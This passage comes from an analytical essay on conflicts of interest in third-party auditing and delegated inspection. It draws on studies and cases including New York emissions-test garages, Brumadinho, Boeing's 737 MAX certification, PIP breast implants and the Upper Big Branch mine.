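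Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Each additional garage within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. The higher estimates allow for the car's model, age and mileage. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, one more nearby garage led to a pass for about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

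To check whether areas with more garages simply had cars in better condition, the researchers looked at garages that bodies such as the police and universities run for their own vehicles. These garages have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more garages nearby. Competition also had little effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Garages that had opened within the past year were especially lenient where they faced competition. Because the price was fixed and they couldn't offer discounts, an easy pass was one way to attract customers.

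The police and university garages also passed about four percentage points fewer vehicles than the commercial ones, even though they were checking their own employers' vehicles. Police cars may wear out faster, which could explain some of the gap. Still, the difference somewhat supports the National Academies' view that an internal checker can be stricter than an outsider who needs repeat business.

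Each extra rival has only a small effect on a garage's leniency. Earlier studies of other testing systems estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed, so most of the leniency must have other causes. A garage with no rival nearby still wants to keep its customers. Licensing fewer auditors is therefore unlikely to fix the problem, but a regulator has reason to worry if its main plan for improving quality is to license more.

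Credit ratings raise the same problem with much more money at stake. A company that issues bonds usually pays the agency that rates them. Duflo and colleagues cite the economists Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by issuers. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business to lose. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that ratings rose after a third large agency entered the market. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge up front. That makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee until it likes the rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

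### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding waste from an iron-ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, and the mud killed 270 people. The mining company Vale owned the dam. In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared it stable. Brazilian rules required these declarations, and Vale hired the firm that signed them.

Brazilian prosecutors allege that Vale and TÜV SÜD knew the dam was unsafe and hid it from the authorities. In January 2020 they charged 11 people from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD with homicide. They also alleged that Vale replaced another consultancy that would not certify the dam. A TÜV SÜD engineer told police that he felt pressure from a Vale manager to sign or lose the contract. These are accusations and testimony, not findings by a court. The case later moved to the federal courts, where prosecutors refiled charges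 in 2023. Vale has disputed the accusation of intent, and TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

In July 2019 a state judge held Vale liable for the damage from the collapse but did not rule on why the certifier had signed.

If the prosecutors are right, an auditor protected its fees, with deadly results. Otherwise, the engineers may have misjudged a difficult calculation, and an auditor picked by the regulator could have made the same mistake. The stability of a dam depends on assumptions about how the waste behaves when wet, so an engineer under pressure can choose optimistic ones without inventing any numbers. Such leniency is harder to expose than a made-up dust reading. Either way, it would have helped to have a second engineer, not hired by Vale, examine the assumptions.

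### Can reputation keep auditors honest?

Defenders of the usual arrangement argue that an auditor's business depends on its reputation. If a firm were caught signing false reports, nobody would trust its reports and companies would stop paying for them. These defenders therefore expect auditors to protect their reputations without much help from the regulator.

Reputation seems to give auditors some reason to do good work, even in Gujarat. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that some auditors there did good work despite the low general standard. These auditors seemed to earn more, both for audits and as consultants, although the estimates were imprecise. Their clients also incurred fewer costly penalties. The paper suggests that some plants pay for an auditor with a good reputation because that reputation keeps the regulator away.

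But only some plants want that, and in Gujarat they were too few to raise standards across the market. An auditor has one reputation with the regulator and another with the companies that might hire it. A plant with something to hide will look for an auditor known to be lenient, and the New York garages show that customers do leave strict testers. A false report also harms an auditor's reputation only if someone discovers it, and a wrongly certified dam can stand for years. TÜV SÜD and the rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis had famous names to protect, but this did not prevent their failures.

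A regulator can make reputation more useful by publishing how often back-checks confirm each auditor's reports. Insurers and investors could then tell careful auditors from careless ones. Reputation can't replace back-checks, though, because the figures would depend on them.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

The most direct way to remove the auditor's reward for leniency is to have the regulator assign the auditor, which some people have also proposed for AI companies. The drawback is a worse match between auditor and site. Random assignment is fine when any competent person can sample waste water, but a refinery needs someone who understands its process. The regulator can limit the draw to qualified auditors and keep each one at a site for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. If only two firms are qualified,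 random assignment makes little difference, because both know they will be assigned to the site again.

An official who assigns auditors could send a friendly one to a favoured company, so assigning them at random is safer.

Pooling fees separates a company's payment from any particular report. Companies can still bear the cost through a levy, as American nuclear plants do through the fees they pay the NRC. The price is hard to set because a flat fee is too high for a simple site and too low for a complicated one, where an auditor may then skip checks. The Gujarat researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so they did not test whether companies would accept a levy.

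The whole Gujarat package appears to have been worth its cost. The researchers put the extra cost to auditors, plants and the regulator at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at about $7,300. They call these figures tentative, partly because they counted only the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution. Both an audit of an offshore platform and the accident it might prevent would cost far more.

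### Rules that leave the company in charge

Many regulators prefer milder rules that let the company keep hiring its auditor, such as rotation, which limits how long an auditor can keep a client. Suppose a client pays $100,000 a year and the auditor expects to keep it for another ten years. Each report then puts $1 million in fees at risk. If being caught in a false report would cost the auditor $2 million, the regulator has to back-check half of all sites to keep the auditor honest. A three-year limit leaves at most $200,000 at risk after the first audit, so back-checking one site in ten is enough.

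That calculation overstates the benefit of rotation because it ignores the other clients an auditor can win by being known as lenient. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and its auditors still hid most violations. Changing the individuals on an audit team is a smaller, cheaper step. The 4 per cent drop in reported violations on repeat visits suggests it would help a little, but each new person has to learn the site, and auditing managers told Short and colleagues that auditors who know a site work faster. Rotation seems worth adding to other rules, but not as the main safeguard.

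A ban on consulting work can matter more when the consulting is worth more than the audit. A New York garage that could test cars but not repair them would risk losing only an $11 or $27 test fee, rather than years of repair work. After accounting scandals in the early 2000s, the United States restricted the other services that financial auditors can sell to companies they audit. As with the EPA's cooling-off period, a broad ban can drive away expert auditors, so a ban limited to the same client and a fixed period is safer.

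The cheapest rule requires the auditor to send the report directly to the regulator. This stops a company from hiding or rewriting an honest report, so there is little reason not to adopt it, although workers may speak less freely to an auditor who reports to the government. But Gujarat's auditors already sent their reports to the board. Direct reporting can't help if the auditor leaves out violations or the regulator barely reads the reports.

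### Back-checks and liability

Of these remedies, only back-checks directly show whether a report was true. Their cost depends on what the auditor was checking. Two people who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two honest auditors can disagree about whether a technician is competent. For a safety plan, the back-checker would do best to concentrate on facts that are unlikely to change within a few weeks, such as the date on a valve's test tag, and to treat differences of judgement as a reason to ask questions before punishing anyone.

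Back-checkers also need oversight. In Gujarat they came from colleges that never competed for the same plants, so they had little reason to cover for the auditors. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that back-checkers and auditors might start to collude over a longer period.

Back-checks also need to lead to penalties. New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of its emissions-testing garages in 2010, at least one for each garage. The state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 as a result of these checks and customers' complaints. The threat of losing a licence was real, yet competition still made garages more lenient in the years that Bennett and colleagues studied. A garage can pass a bad car on most days and follow the rules when it suspects it is being checked.

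Making auditors liable for the harm that follows a false report gives them more to lose by filing one, and it costs the regulator almost nothing until something goes wrong. It is a weaker deterrent for a small consultancy, which could never pay for the damage from a collapsed dam. Heavy liability can also drive careful firms out of the market or lead them to fill their reports with warnings that protect the auditor but give the reader little information. Courts have to distinguish dishonest judgements from mistaken ones. A year after the Brumadinho collapse, prosecutors were only beginning their case against the people who certified the dam. A regulator that back-checks audits can strike off a dishonest auditor before a dam collapses.

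## Checking delegated to manufacturers and certifiers

Delegated checkers have more power than auditors because their approval counts as the regulator's own, although the regulator stays legally responsible for the result. Lloyd's Register once approved British oil platforms in this way. In American aviation, most delegated checkers are engineers who work for the manufacturer. In Europe, medical device manufacturers hire certification bodies, most of which are private firms.

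### Boeing engineers who act for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner, but for more than 50 years it has let people in the industry do part of this work. Under the older system, the FAA itself appointed each engineer who did it. An engineer might work for Boeing, but an FAA official supervised the work and dealt with the engineer regularly.

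In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of its own employees who act for the agency. Boeing chose and managed about 1,500 of these employees with little FAA involvement, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing also paid them and supervised their work.

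Designees examine designs and test results and decide whether they meet the FAA's rules. The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep anything new or critical to safety for its own engineers. It reviews the designees' work before issuing the type certificate, which approves the whole design. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification tasks for their own aircraft. Stein and colleagues class aircraft certification as a regime in which public bodies are heavily involved in both collecting and judging evidence, which describes the FAA's legal role better than its share of the work.

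The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff in 2019. Only 24 were engineers, or one for every 62 designees, and they also had their own certification work. Designees usually took their concerns to Boeing managers and advisers, who decided what to pass on. This spared the FAA's experts many routine questions, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that it kept designees from speaking freely to the agency. The FAA can remove a bad designee but seldom does, and in one case under the older system, removal took more than three years.

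A designee can also end up checking their own work. An engineer named Kucera told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test General Electric engines for the FAA while preparing them to pass the same tests.

### The 737 MAX flight-control software

Boeing developed the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design, to compete with a new Airbus. Larger engines in a different position changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from this sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

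In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. These included the plans for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers, then handed them over to Boeing as the project went on.

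Several warnings reached Boeing's designees but not the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four designees knew about this test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

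In 2015 a designee asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS, and colleagues largely dismissed the concern. In 2016 a designee questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating. Boeing decided this broke no requirement and made only minor adjustments. Together, these two problems were much of what went wrong in the crashes.

Boeing also played down how new the software was. At a 2013 meeting, employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A designee approved this description. In March 2016, managers gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the change let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

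In terms of the deterrence formula, the designees were good at looking (q) and noticing (d), but reporting to the regulator (r) failed. An outside auditor might not have thought to ask about the sensor. No rule specifically required designees to pass on such concerns. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the designees who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew about the survey but did not think pressure was a significant problem.

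### What the inquiries found

The committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had captured the agency. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the charge of capture is partly a matter of judgement. However, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, reached similar conclusions about the oversight in 2021. It found that Boeing's arrangements did not give designees enough independence, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the documents Boeing submitted would not have allowed an independent reviewer to understand MCAS fully.

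The watchdog also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The 737 MAX shows that an aircraft can pass a compliance check and still be unsafe. The process for a new version of an old model focused on the changes, which made it easier to treat MCAS as a small addition than to ask how it would affect the whole aircraft and its crew.

Problems within the FAA also contributed. Its offices did not share what they knew about MCAS with one another. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own specialists on other matters, including protection of the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft, the 787. Boeing influenced those decisions even though the FAA had not delegated them.

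### The 2020 reform law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command. Before delegating the review of a critical design feature, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. It must also approve each new designee and give designees an FAA adviser they can talk to directly. Managers who interfere with designees' work for the FAA can be fined.

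These provisions closely address the MCAS failures, but they could not change Boeing's culture at once. In August 2021 the FAA told Boeing that its culture "appears to hamper" designees' open communication with the agency (Stars and Stripes, 2021). The FAA had surveyed 32 of about 1,400 designees, and 35 per cent described conditions that did not support independence, according to American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing's Safety Oversight*. Those were only 11 people, and the law was eight months old, but the result is close to that of Boeing's own survey five years earlier.

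The law also set up an independent panel, which published its findings in early 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through designees' pay and the rankings that decide who loses work first in a downturn. A direct line to the FAA is less useful to engineers who expect retaliation for using it.

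The watchdog had made 14 recommendations, and two were still open in June 2026. One of these was to update the rule on changes to existing models so that it deals properly with new technology, the gap MCAS had exposed.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use as an exit. Eight people had minor injuries, according to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door Plug Final Report*. Workers had removed the plug's bolts during repairs at Boeing's factory, and nobody had put them back.

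Boeing's procedures allowed only certain technicians to open or close the door plug, and none of them was working when someone closed it. Nobody properly recorded the job, so no quality inspector checked it, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*.

The NTSB put most of the blame on Boeing. It also found that the FAA had failed to make sure Boeing fixed "repetitive and systemic" faults in its factories, according to WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*. Fox Business' *NTSB blames Boeing, FAA in terrifying Alaska Airlines door blowout* reported that the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the problems should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA.

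Unlike the MCAS failure, the door plug failure was a production fault, and delegation explains less of it. Since 2019 the FAA's own staff had issued the airworthiness certificate that clears each new MAX to fly, including the one for this aircraft. By that stage the cabin wall hid the plug's bolts, so to catch the fault an inspector would have had to be on the factory floor earlier or notice the gap in the repair records. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too heavily on paperwork audits.

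The FAA sent more inspectors to the factory and capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. It has since loosened these controls. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, and in October it raised the cap to 42. From late September 2025 it again let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, the final check on an aircraft, for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA staff taking alternate weeks.

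The FAA could also use the alternate weeks to test its delegates. If its own staff regularly find more faults than Boeing's do, Boeing's staff may be missing some or ignoring them. The comparison would resemble the Gujarat back-checks, but Boeing knows whose week it is, so it could prepare its best aircraft for the FAA.

### Europe's notified bodies and the PIP implants

Before selling a higher-risk medical device in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body. National governments authorise these organisations, and a manufacturer can choose one from any member state. The notified body reviews the manufacturer's quality system and, for the riskiest devices, the design. It then visits the factory to check that production still matches what it approved. The notified body therefore checks both adequacy and compliance, and the manufacturer pays for both checks,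 which creates the conflict of interest already described.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) exploited this system for years. It had approval to make breast implants with medical-grade silicone gel but filled many of them with a cheaper industrial silicone. Its notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland, which is separate from the TÜV SÜD of the Brumadinho case. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide evidence of the unapproved silicone before the certifier arrived.

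French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

A check of PIP's purchases might have exposed the fraud sooner. If a company sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, it needs 30 tonnes of approved gel. If its invoices show purchases of only 10 tonnes, most of the implants contain something else. Staff can hide drums of silicone for a day more easily than they can fake years of invoices that also match the supplier's records.

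Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the European Court of Justice what EU law required of the certifier.

In February 2017 the European court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court accepted that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients could claim damages. The German court then rejected Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had any such evidence. But in 2021 an appeal court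 in Paris held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The ruling left a gap that a dishonest manufacturer could use. A certifier had to investigate only if it had grounds for suspicion, and a certifier that announces its visits and never looks at invoices is unlikely to find any. The court was interpreting the law as it stood, so it was up to legislators to close the gap.

The European Commission had already begun to do so. In 2013 it recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits at least once every three years. It wanted at least two auditors to spend at least a day on site and check a recently made device against its approved design and records. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which applied from May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory but set a lower minimum of one every five years. Auditors must also test samples from production. Surprise visits make it harder to hide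 the drums, and the tests could identify the wrong silicone even if auditors don't find any drums.

### Losing the skill to judge the checkers

An agency that delegates its checks needs people who can tell when a delegate is wrong. Engineers learn to do this mostly by making findings themselves. If the agency gives most of that work to the manufacturer, its new engineers get less practice, and the agency then has more reason to delegate the next difficult task.

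The FAA office overseeing Boeing seems to have been in this position. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, it had only six senior engineers and two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of the engineers were new and had little certification experience. The review warned that the FAA's engineers may have lacked the insight to assess the MAX because they had not been involved enough in the work. In an FAA survey, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

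Supervisors who cannot judge an engineering argument can still check whether the forms are complete. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of companies with Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets them do certification work on the agency's behalf, often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious safety problems. In 2024, after a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, FAA Administrator Mike Whitaker said the agency had focused too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections.

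It is hard to say how much of this resulted from delegation. The FAA delegated partly because it already had too few engineers, and it might have struggled to keep experienced ones even if it had not delegated. But once it depended on Boeing's engineers, it had little capacity to take work back when a project proved riskier than expected. On the MAX, it handed over more tasks even as Boeing was making MCAS more powerful.

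In Europe, national authorities supervise certifiers of products ranging from contact lenses to heart valves, and a small country can't employ specialists in all of these. Under the 2017 regulation, experts from other countries and the Commission therefore help assess each certifier, or "notified body". The PIP breast implant case is weaker evidence than the Boeing 737 MAX that regulators lose skill when they delegate checking. French inspectors recognised the fraud once they entered PIP's factory, but for years the certifier's approvals had given them little reason to inspect it.

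The US Food and Drug Administration had sent an inspector to PIP's factory in 2000 and then written to Mas about serious faults in how the company made its saline-filled implants. The inspection shows that a regulator with its own inspectors could find faults at a factory whose quality system a notified body had approved. The fraud involved silicone implants, however, so the inspection doesn't prove that a government inspector would have caught it.

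### The case for keeping delegation

A regulator that did all the checks itself would have to be much larger. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to take over all the delegated work. If the $1.8 billion is a yearly cost, it comes to $180,000 per employee, and at that rate replacing Boeing's 1,500 designees would cost about $270 million a year. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, so a fee on the industry could probably cover the cost. Finding the engineers would be harder, because many of the people who understand a new Boeing aircraft already work for Boeing.

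Supporters also point to aviation's safety record. The FAA reported in 2018 that the share of passengers killed in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95 per cent in 20 years. Only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline between 2010 and 2018. An advisory committee that the transportation secretary appointed after the MAX crashes concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and had contributed to this record.

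The record makes it hard to argue that delegation is always dangerous. But it covers only American airlines, so it leaves out the 346 people who died on Indonesian and Ethiopian flights in the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had approved. Airliners also stay in service for decades, and many of those flying between 2010 and 2018 were designed before ODA, so they are better evidence for the earlier system, in which the FAA chose its own designees. Boeing developed both the MAX and the 787 under ODA, and regulators grounded both, the 787 after its batteries caught fire in 2013. Pilot training, air traffic control and engines also improved over the same period, so it is unclear from the figures how much certification contributed.

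Even if the FAA took back all of the work, its checks would not necessarily be independent. Before letting the MAX fly again, the FAA tested how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing inappropriately influenced those tests.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended more direct FAA involvement in the safety-critical parts of a design, but did not ask the agency to take over everything. For the MAX, the FAA could have kept approval of the MCAS documents and left the routine parts to designees. It would still have needed engineers experienced enough to recognise that a small addition to an old system could bring down the aircraft.

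## How often inspectors come and whether they give notice

PIP's staff could hide the drums of industrial silicone because the certifier told them when it was coming. Inspectors, auditors and delegates all have to decide how often to visit, whether to warn the company and which sites to visit most. The time of day can also affect how many faults an inspector writes down.

### One random visit in California

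Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, so a before-and-after comparison can mislead here, as it can with chemical plant audits. Random selection avoids this problem, and between 1996 and 2006 California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The estimates are imprecise, and the true fall in injuries could be anywhere from about 2 to more than 15 per cent.

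Levine (2012) told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims rather than using the companies' own injury logs. Inspectors often tell a company to keep fuller logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous after a visit when only its paperwork has changed.

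The inspections did not seem to harm the companies. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had gone out of business, against 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Jobs and pay showed no clear change. The estimated effect on sales was also close to zero, but too rough to rule out a fall of 8 per cent. Levine estimated that one inspection avoided very roughly $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years.

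In a review with the same title as the study, the US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence as moderate. Cal/OSHA picked firms at random, but the researchers did not know the full list it picked from, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the random visits to carry out. But the inspected and comparison firms had similar injury trends beforehand, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the fall in injuries.

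The California firms each had a single site, with an average of 34 employees, and the injuries were mostly everyday ones. The comparison of chemical plants' accident records showed that everyday injuries are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The California result is therefore good evidence that a visit can change behavior at a workplace, but much weaker evidence that one would prevent a disaster on a gas platform.

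### Twice as many visits in Gujarat

More visits had much less effect in Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, alongside the experiment on auditors' pay. They also assigned the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the rest.

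Each group had 480 plants, according to the supplement to Duflo and colleagues' paper. In the year before the study, the plants averaged about 1.2 inspections each, and about 40 per cent received fewer than the rules required. The officials who decided on punishments did not know which group a plant belonged to, so they could not have gone easier on one group.

The researchers attributed the weak result to where the extra visits went. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it gave half of them less than one inspection a year, while a plant it expected to be among the dirtiest might get ten. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the extra visits, which were assigned at random. According to the researchers' model, inspections assigned by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

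A visit also achieves little unless someone acts on it. At each stage of their dealings with plants in the comparison group, officials left the plant alone about 83 per cent of the time. One plant's file shows how much work it took when they did act. Inspectors visited in September 2008, and the regulator ordered the plant to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment about two weeks later. Inspectors came back twice within a week and apparently found it inadequate, because in May the regulator ordered the plant to close again. The regulator let it restart in late June, after it had changed its production process. By contrast, a letter reminding plants of the pollution limits had no clear effect.

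The two studies can be reconciled because they tested different things. The California study compared a visit with no visit, at firms in dangerous industries. The Gujarat experiment tested adding visits to those the regulator was already making, which included many to the worst plants. The first visit to a neglected site probably does far more good than the third visit to a site with little wrong.

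The companies' own interests probably also mattered. An employer that prevents injuries saves on compensation, whereas a factory that cleans its waste water pays for equipment that mainly benefits its neighbours. An operator of a hazardous plant is somewhere between the two, because an explosion would ruin the company but also harm people outside it.

### Warnings at the Upper Big Branch mine

At American coal mines, the operator writes a ventilation plan, which governs airflow, and a roof control plan, which sets out how it will hold up the roof. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) approves both. Under the U.S. Code, MSHA inspectors must examine every underground mine in its entirety at least four times a year, and nobody may receive advance notice of an inspection. Doran and Lopez (2022), in *What qualifies as ‘advance notice’ under the Mine Act?*, explain that before the 1977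 Mine Act, people commonly telephoned mines to warn that inspectors were coming.

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Methane caught fire near the coal-cutting machine, and a small gas explosion then set off coal dust that the company had let build up through the mine.

MSHA inspected Upper Big Branch often before the explosion. *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, the agency's official investigation by Page, Watkins and colleagues, reports that regular inspections took between 266 and 529 hours in each of the five preceding quarters. Inspectors also made 40 spot inspections over those 15 months. In the 2009 fiscal year, they issued more orders for serious, negligent violations there than at any other U.S. coal mine.

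But the inspectors seldom saw how the mine normally ran. When they arrived, a guard at the entrance alerted the dispatcher, who called the foremen underground by radio or mine telephone. Several dispatchers testified that senior managers had told them to do this and that there would be consequences if they didn't. Crews then hurried to spread rock dust, a powder that keeps coal dust from burning, and to tighten the curtains that direct air towards the coal face. Managers sent more air to the section the inspector was heading for, which left less for miners working elsewhere. If a crew could not fix a hazard in time, the foreman stopped work there, so the inspector never saw the section in production.

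A jury later convicted the mine's head of security of lying to investigators about the warnings and of ordering a miner to get rid of documents. International Coal News reported that prosecutors also charged a superintendent with conspiring to give advance notice of inspections, falsify examination records and change the ventilation before inspectors got underground.

Some of the faults could not have been fixed between a warning and the inspector's arrival. The roof control plan called for two rows of extra supports in the tunnel that carried air away from the coal face, and the company had installed only one, according to MSHA. Part of the roof fell, restricting the airflow and letting methane build up where the explosion started. A crew could not have installed the second row while an inspector travelled from the gate, so an announced visit could have exposed this breach as well as a surprise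 visit could, provided the inspector reached the tunnel. Reaching it would have been difficult, because the missing supports also kept the company's own examiners from checking the tunnel properly.

The company also noted some hazards in its internal production and maintenance books but left them out of the examination book it had to show inspectors. Even an inspector who arrives without warning therefore needs to ask for the maintenance book as well as the examination book.

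### When warning does little harm

Inspectors find it hard to arrive unannounced at a mine because it usually has few entrances and the ride to the coal face may be long. ISHN's *Illegal and advance notice of mine inspections still going on* reported that after the disaster, a dispatcher at another West Virginia mine phoned a foreman to tell him that federal and state inspectors were headed underground. The Department of Labor (2021) argued in a legal brief that the ban on advance notice also covers warnings given implicitly or in code. This is sensible but difficult to enforce, since miners need their telephones to stay safe. One inspector could sit with the dispatcher while another goes underground, but each inspection would then require two inspectors.

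An offshore crew nearly always has some warning of an inspection, because inspectors arrive by helicopter or boat. The visits are still useful, since warning can prompt the crew to do overdue work, such as testing a relief valve. In mines, rock dust spread in a hurry before an inspection still protects miners, at least for a while. Notice also lets the company have the right engineer and records ready, and lets the inspector come during a shutdown, when the crew can open equipment.

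Redirecting air at Upper Big Branch brought no such benefit, because it moved the danger to other miners and ended when the inspector left. Before giving notice, a regulator should therefore ask whether a company could use the time to repair a fault or only to hide it.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

A company can also prepare for an unannounced check if it can predict the date. Some of the air monitors that regulators use to enforce the US Clean Air Act run only every sixth day, on a fixed schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to measure the air in these areas on all six days. The air was significantly worse when the monitors were off, because polluters briefly cut back on monitored days. The difference was greatest when pollution was high and the city risked breaking the limit.

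The counties with the largest gaps tended to have wood product factories and mines, according to the American Economic Association. Cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped companies coordinate the reductions. Cities can face penalties if their air breaks the standard, so they also had a reason to want clean readings.

Suppose a factory emits 100 units on each of the five unmonitored days and 60 on the monitored one. Its true average is about 93, but the official record shows 60. Monitoring every day would fix this but would require six times as many readings. Choosing one day in six at random and keeping the choice secret would take the same number of readings as now, and the factory would not know which days it could pollute more without being recorded.

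This works only if the people who run the monitors can be trusted with the secret. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether local governments switched off monitors on days when they expected bad air. It covered more than 1,300 American monitors and found clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

Continuous, automatic measurement leaves fewer gaps to exploit. China introduced it in its cities partly because it suspected local officials of tampering with readings. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported levels of coarse dust immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. The old figures had probably been too low, since the air itself was unlikely to have become dirtier so suddenly.

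Automatic monitors still need maintenance, and whoever does it may benefit from a low reading. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper on the private firms that run China's monitoring stations, found that air pollution dropped noticeably around the time a city signed other contracts with the firm that ran its monitors. On a platform, a pressure recorder could send its data straight to the regulator, but the regulator would still need to check the recorder.

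### Choosing which sites to visit

The Gujarat result supports visiting suspicious sites more often, and the earlier deterrence example shows why. In that example, the agency had to visit more than 35 per cent of sites to make a breach unprofitable but managed only 20 per cent. If it has two visits a year for ten platforms and spreads them evenly, each platform has a 20 per cent chance of a visit, and none is deterred.

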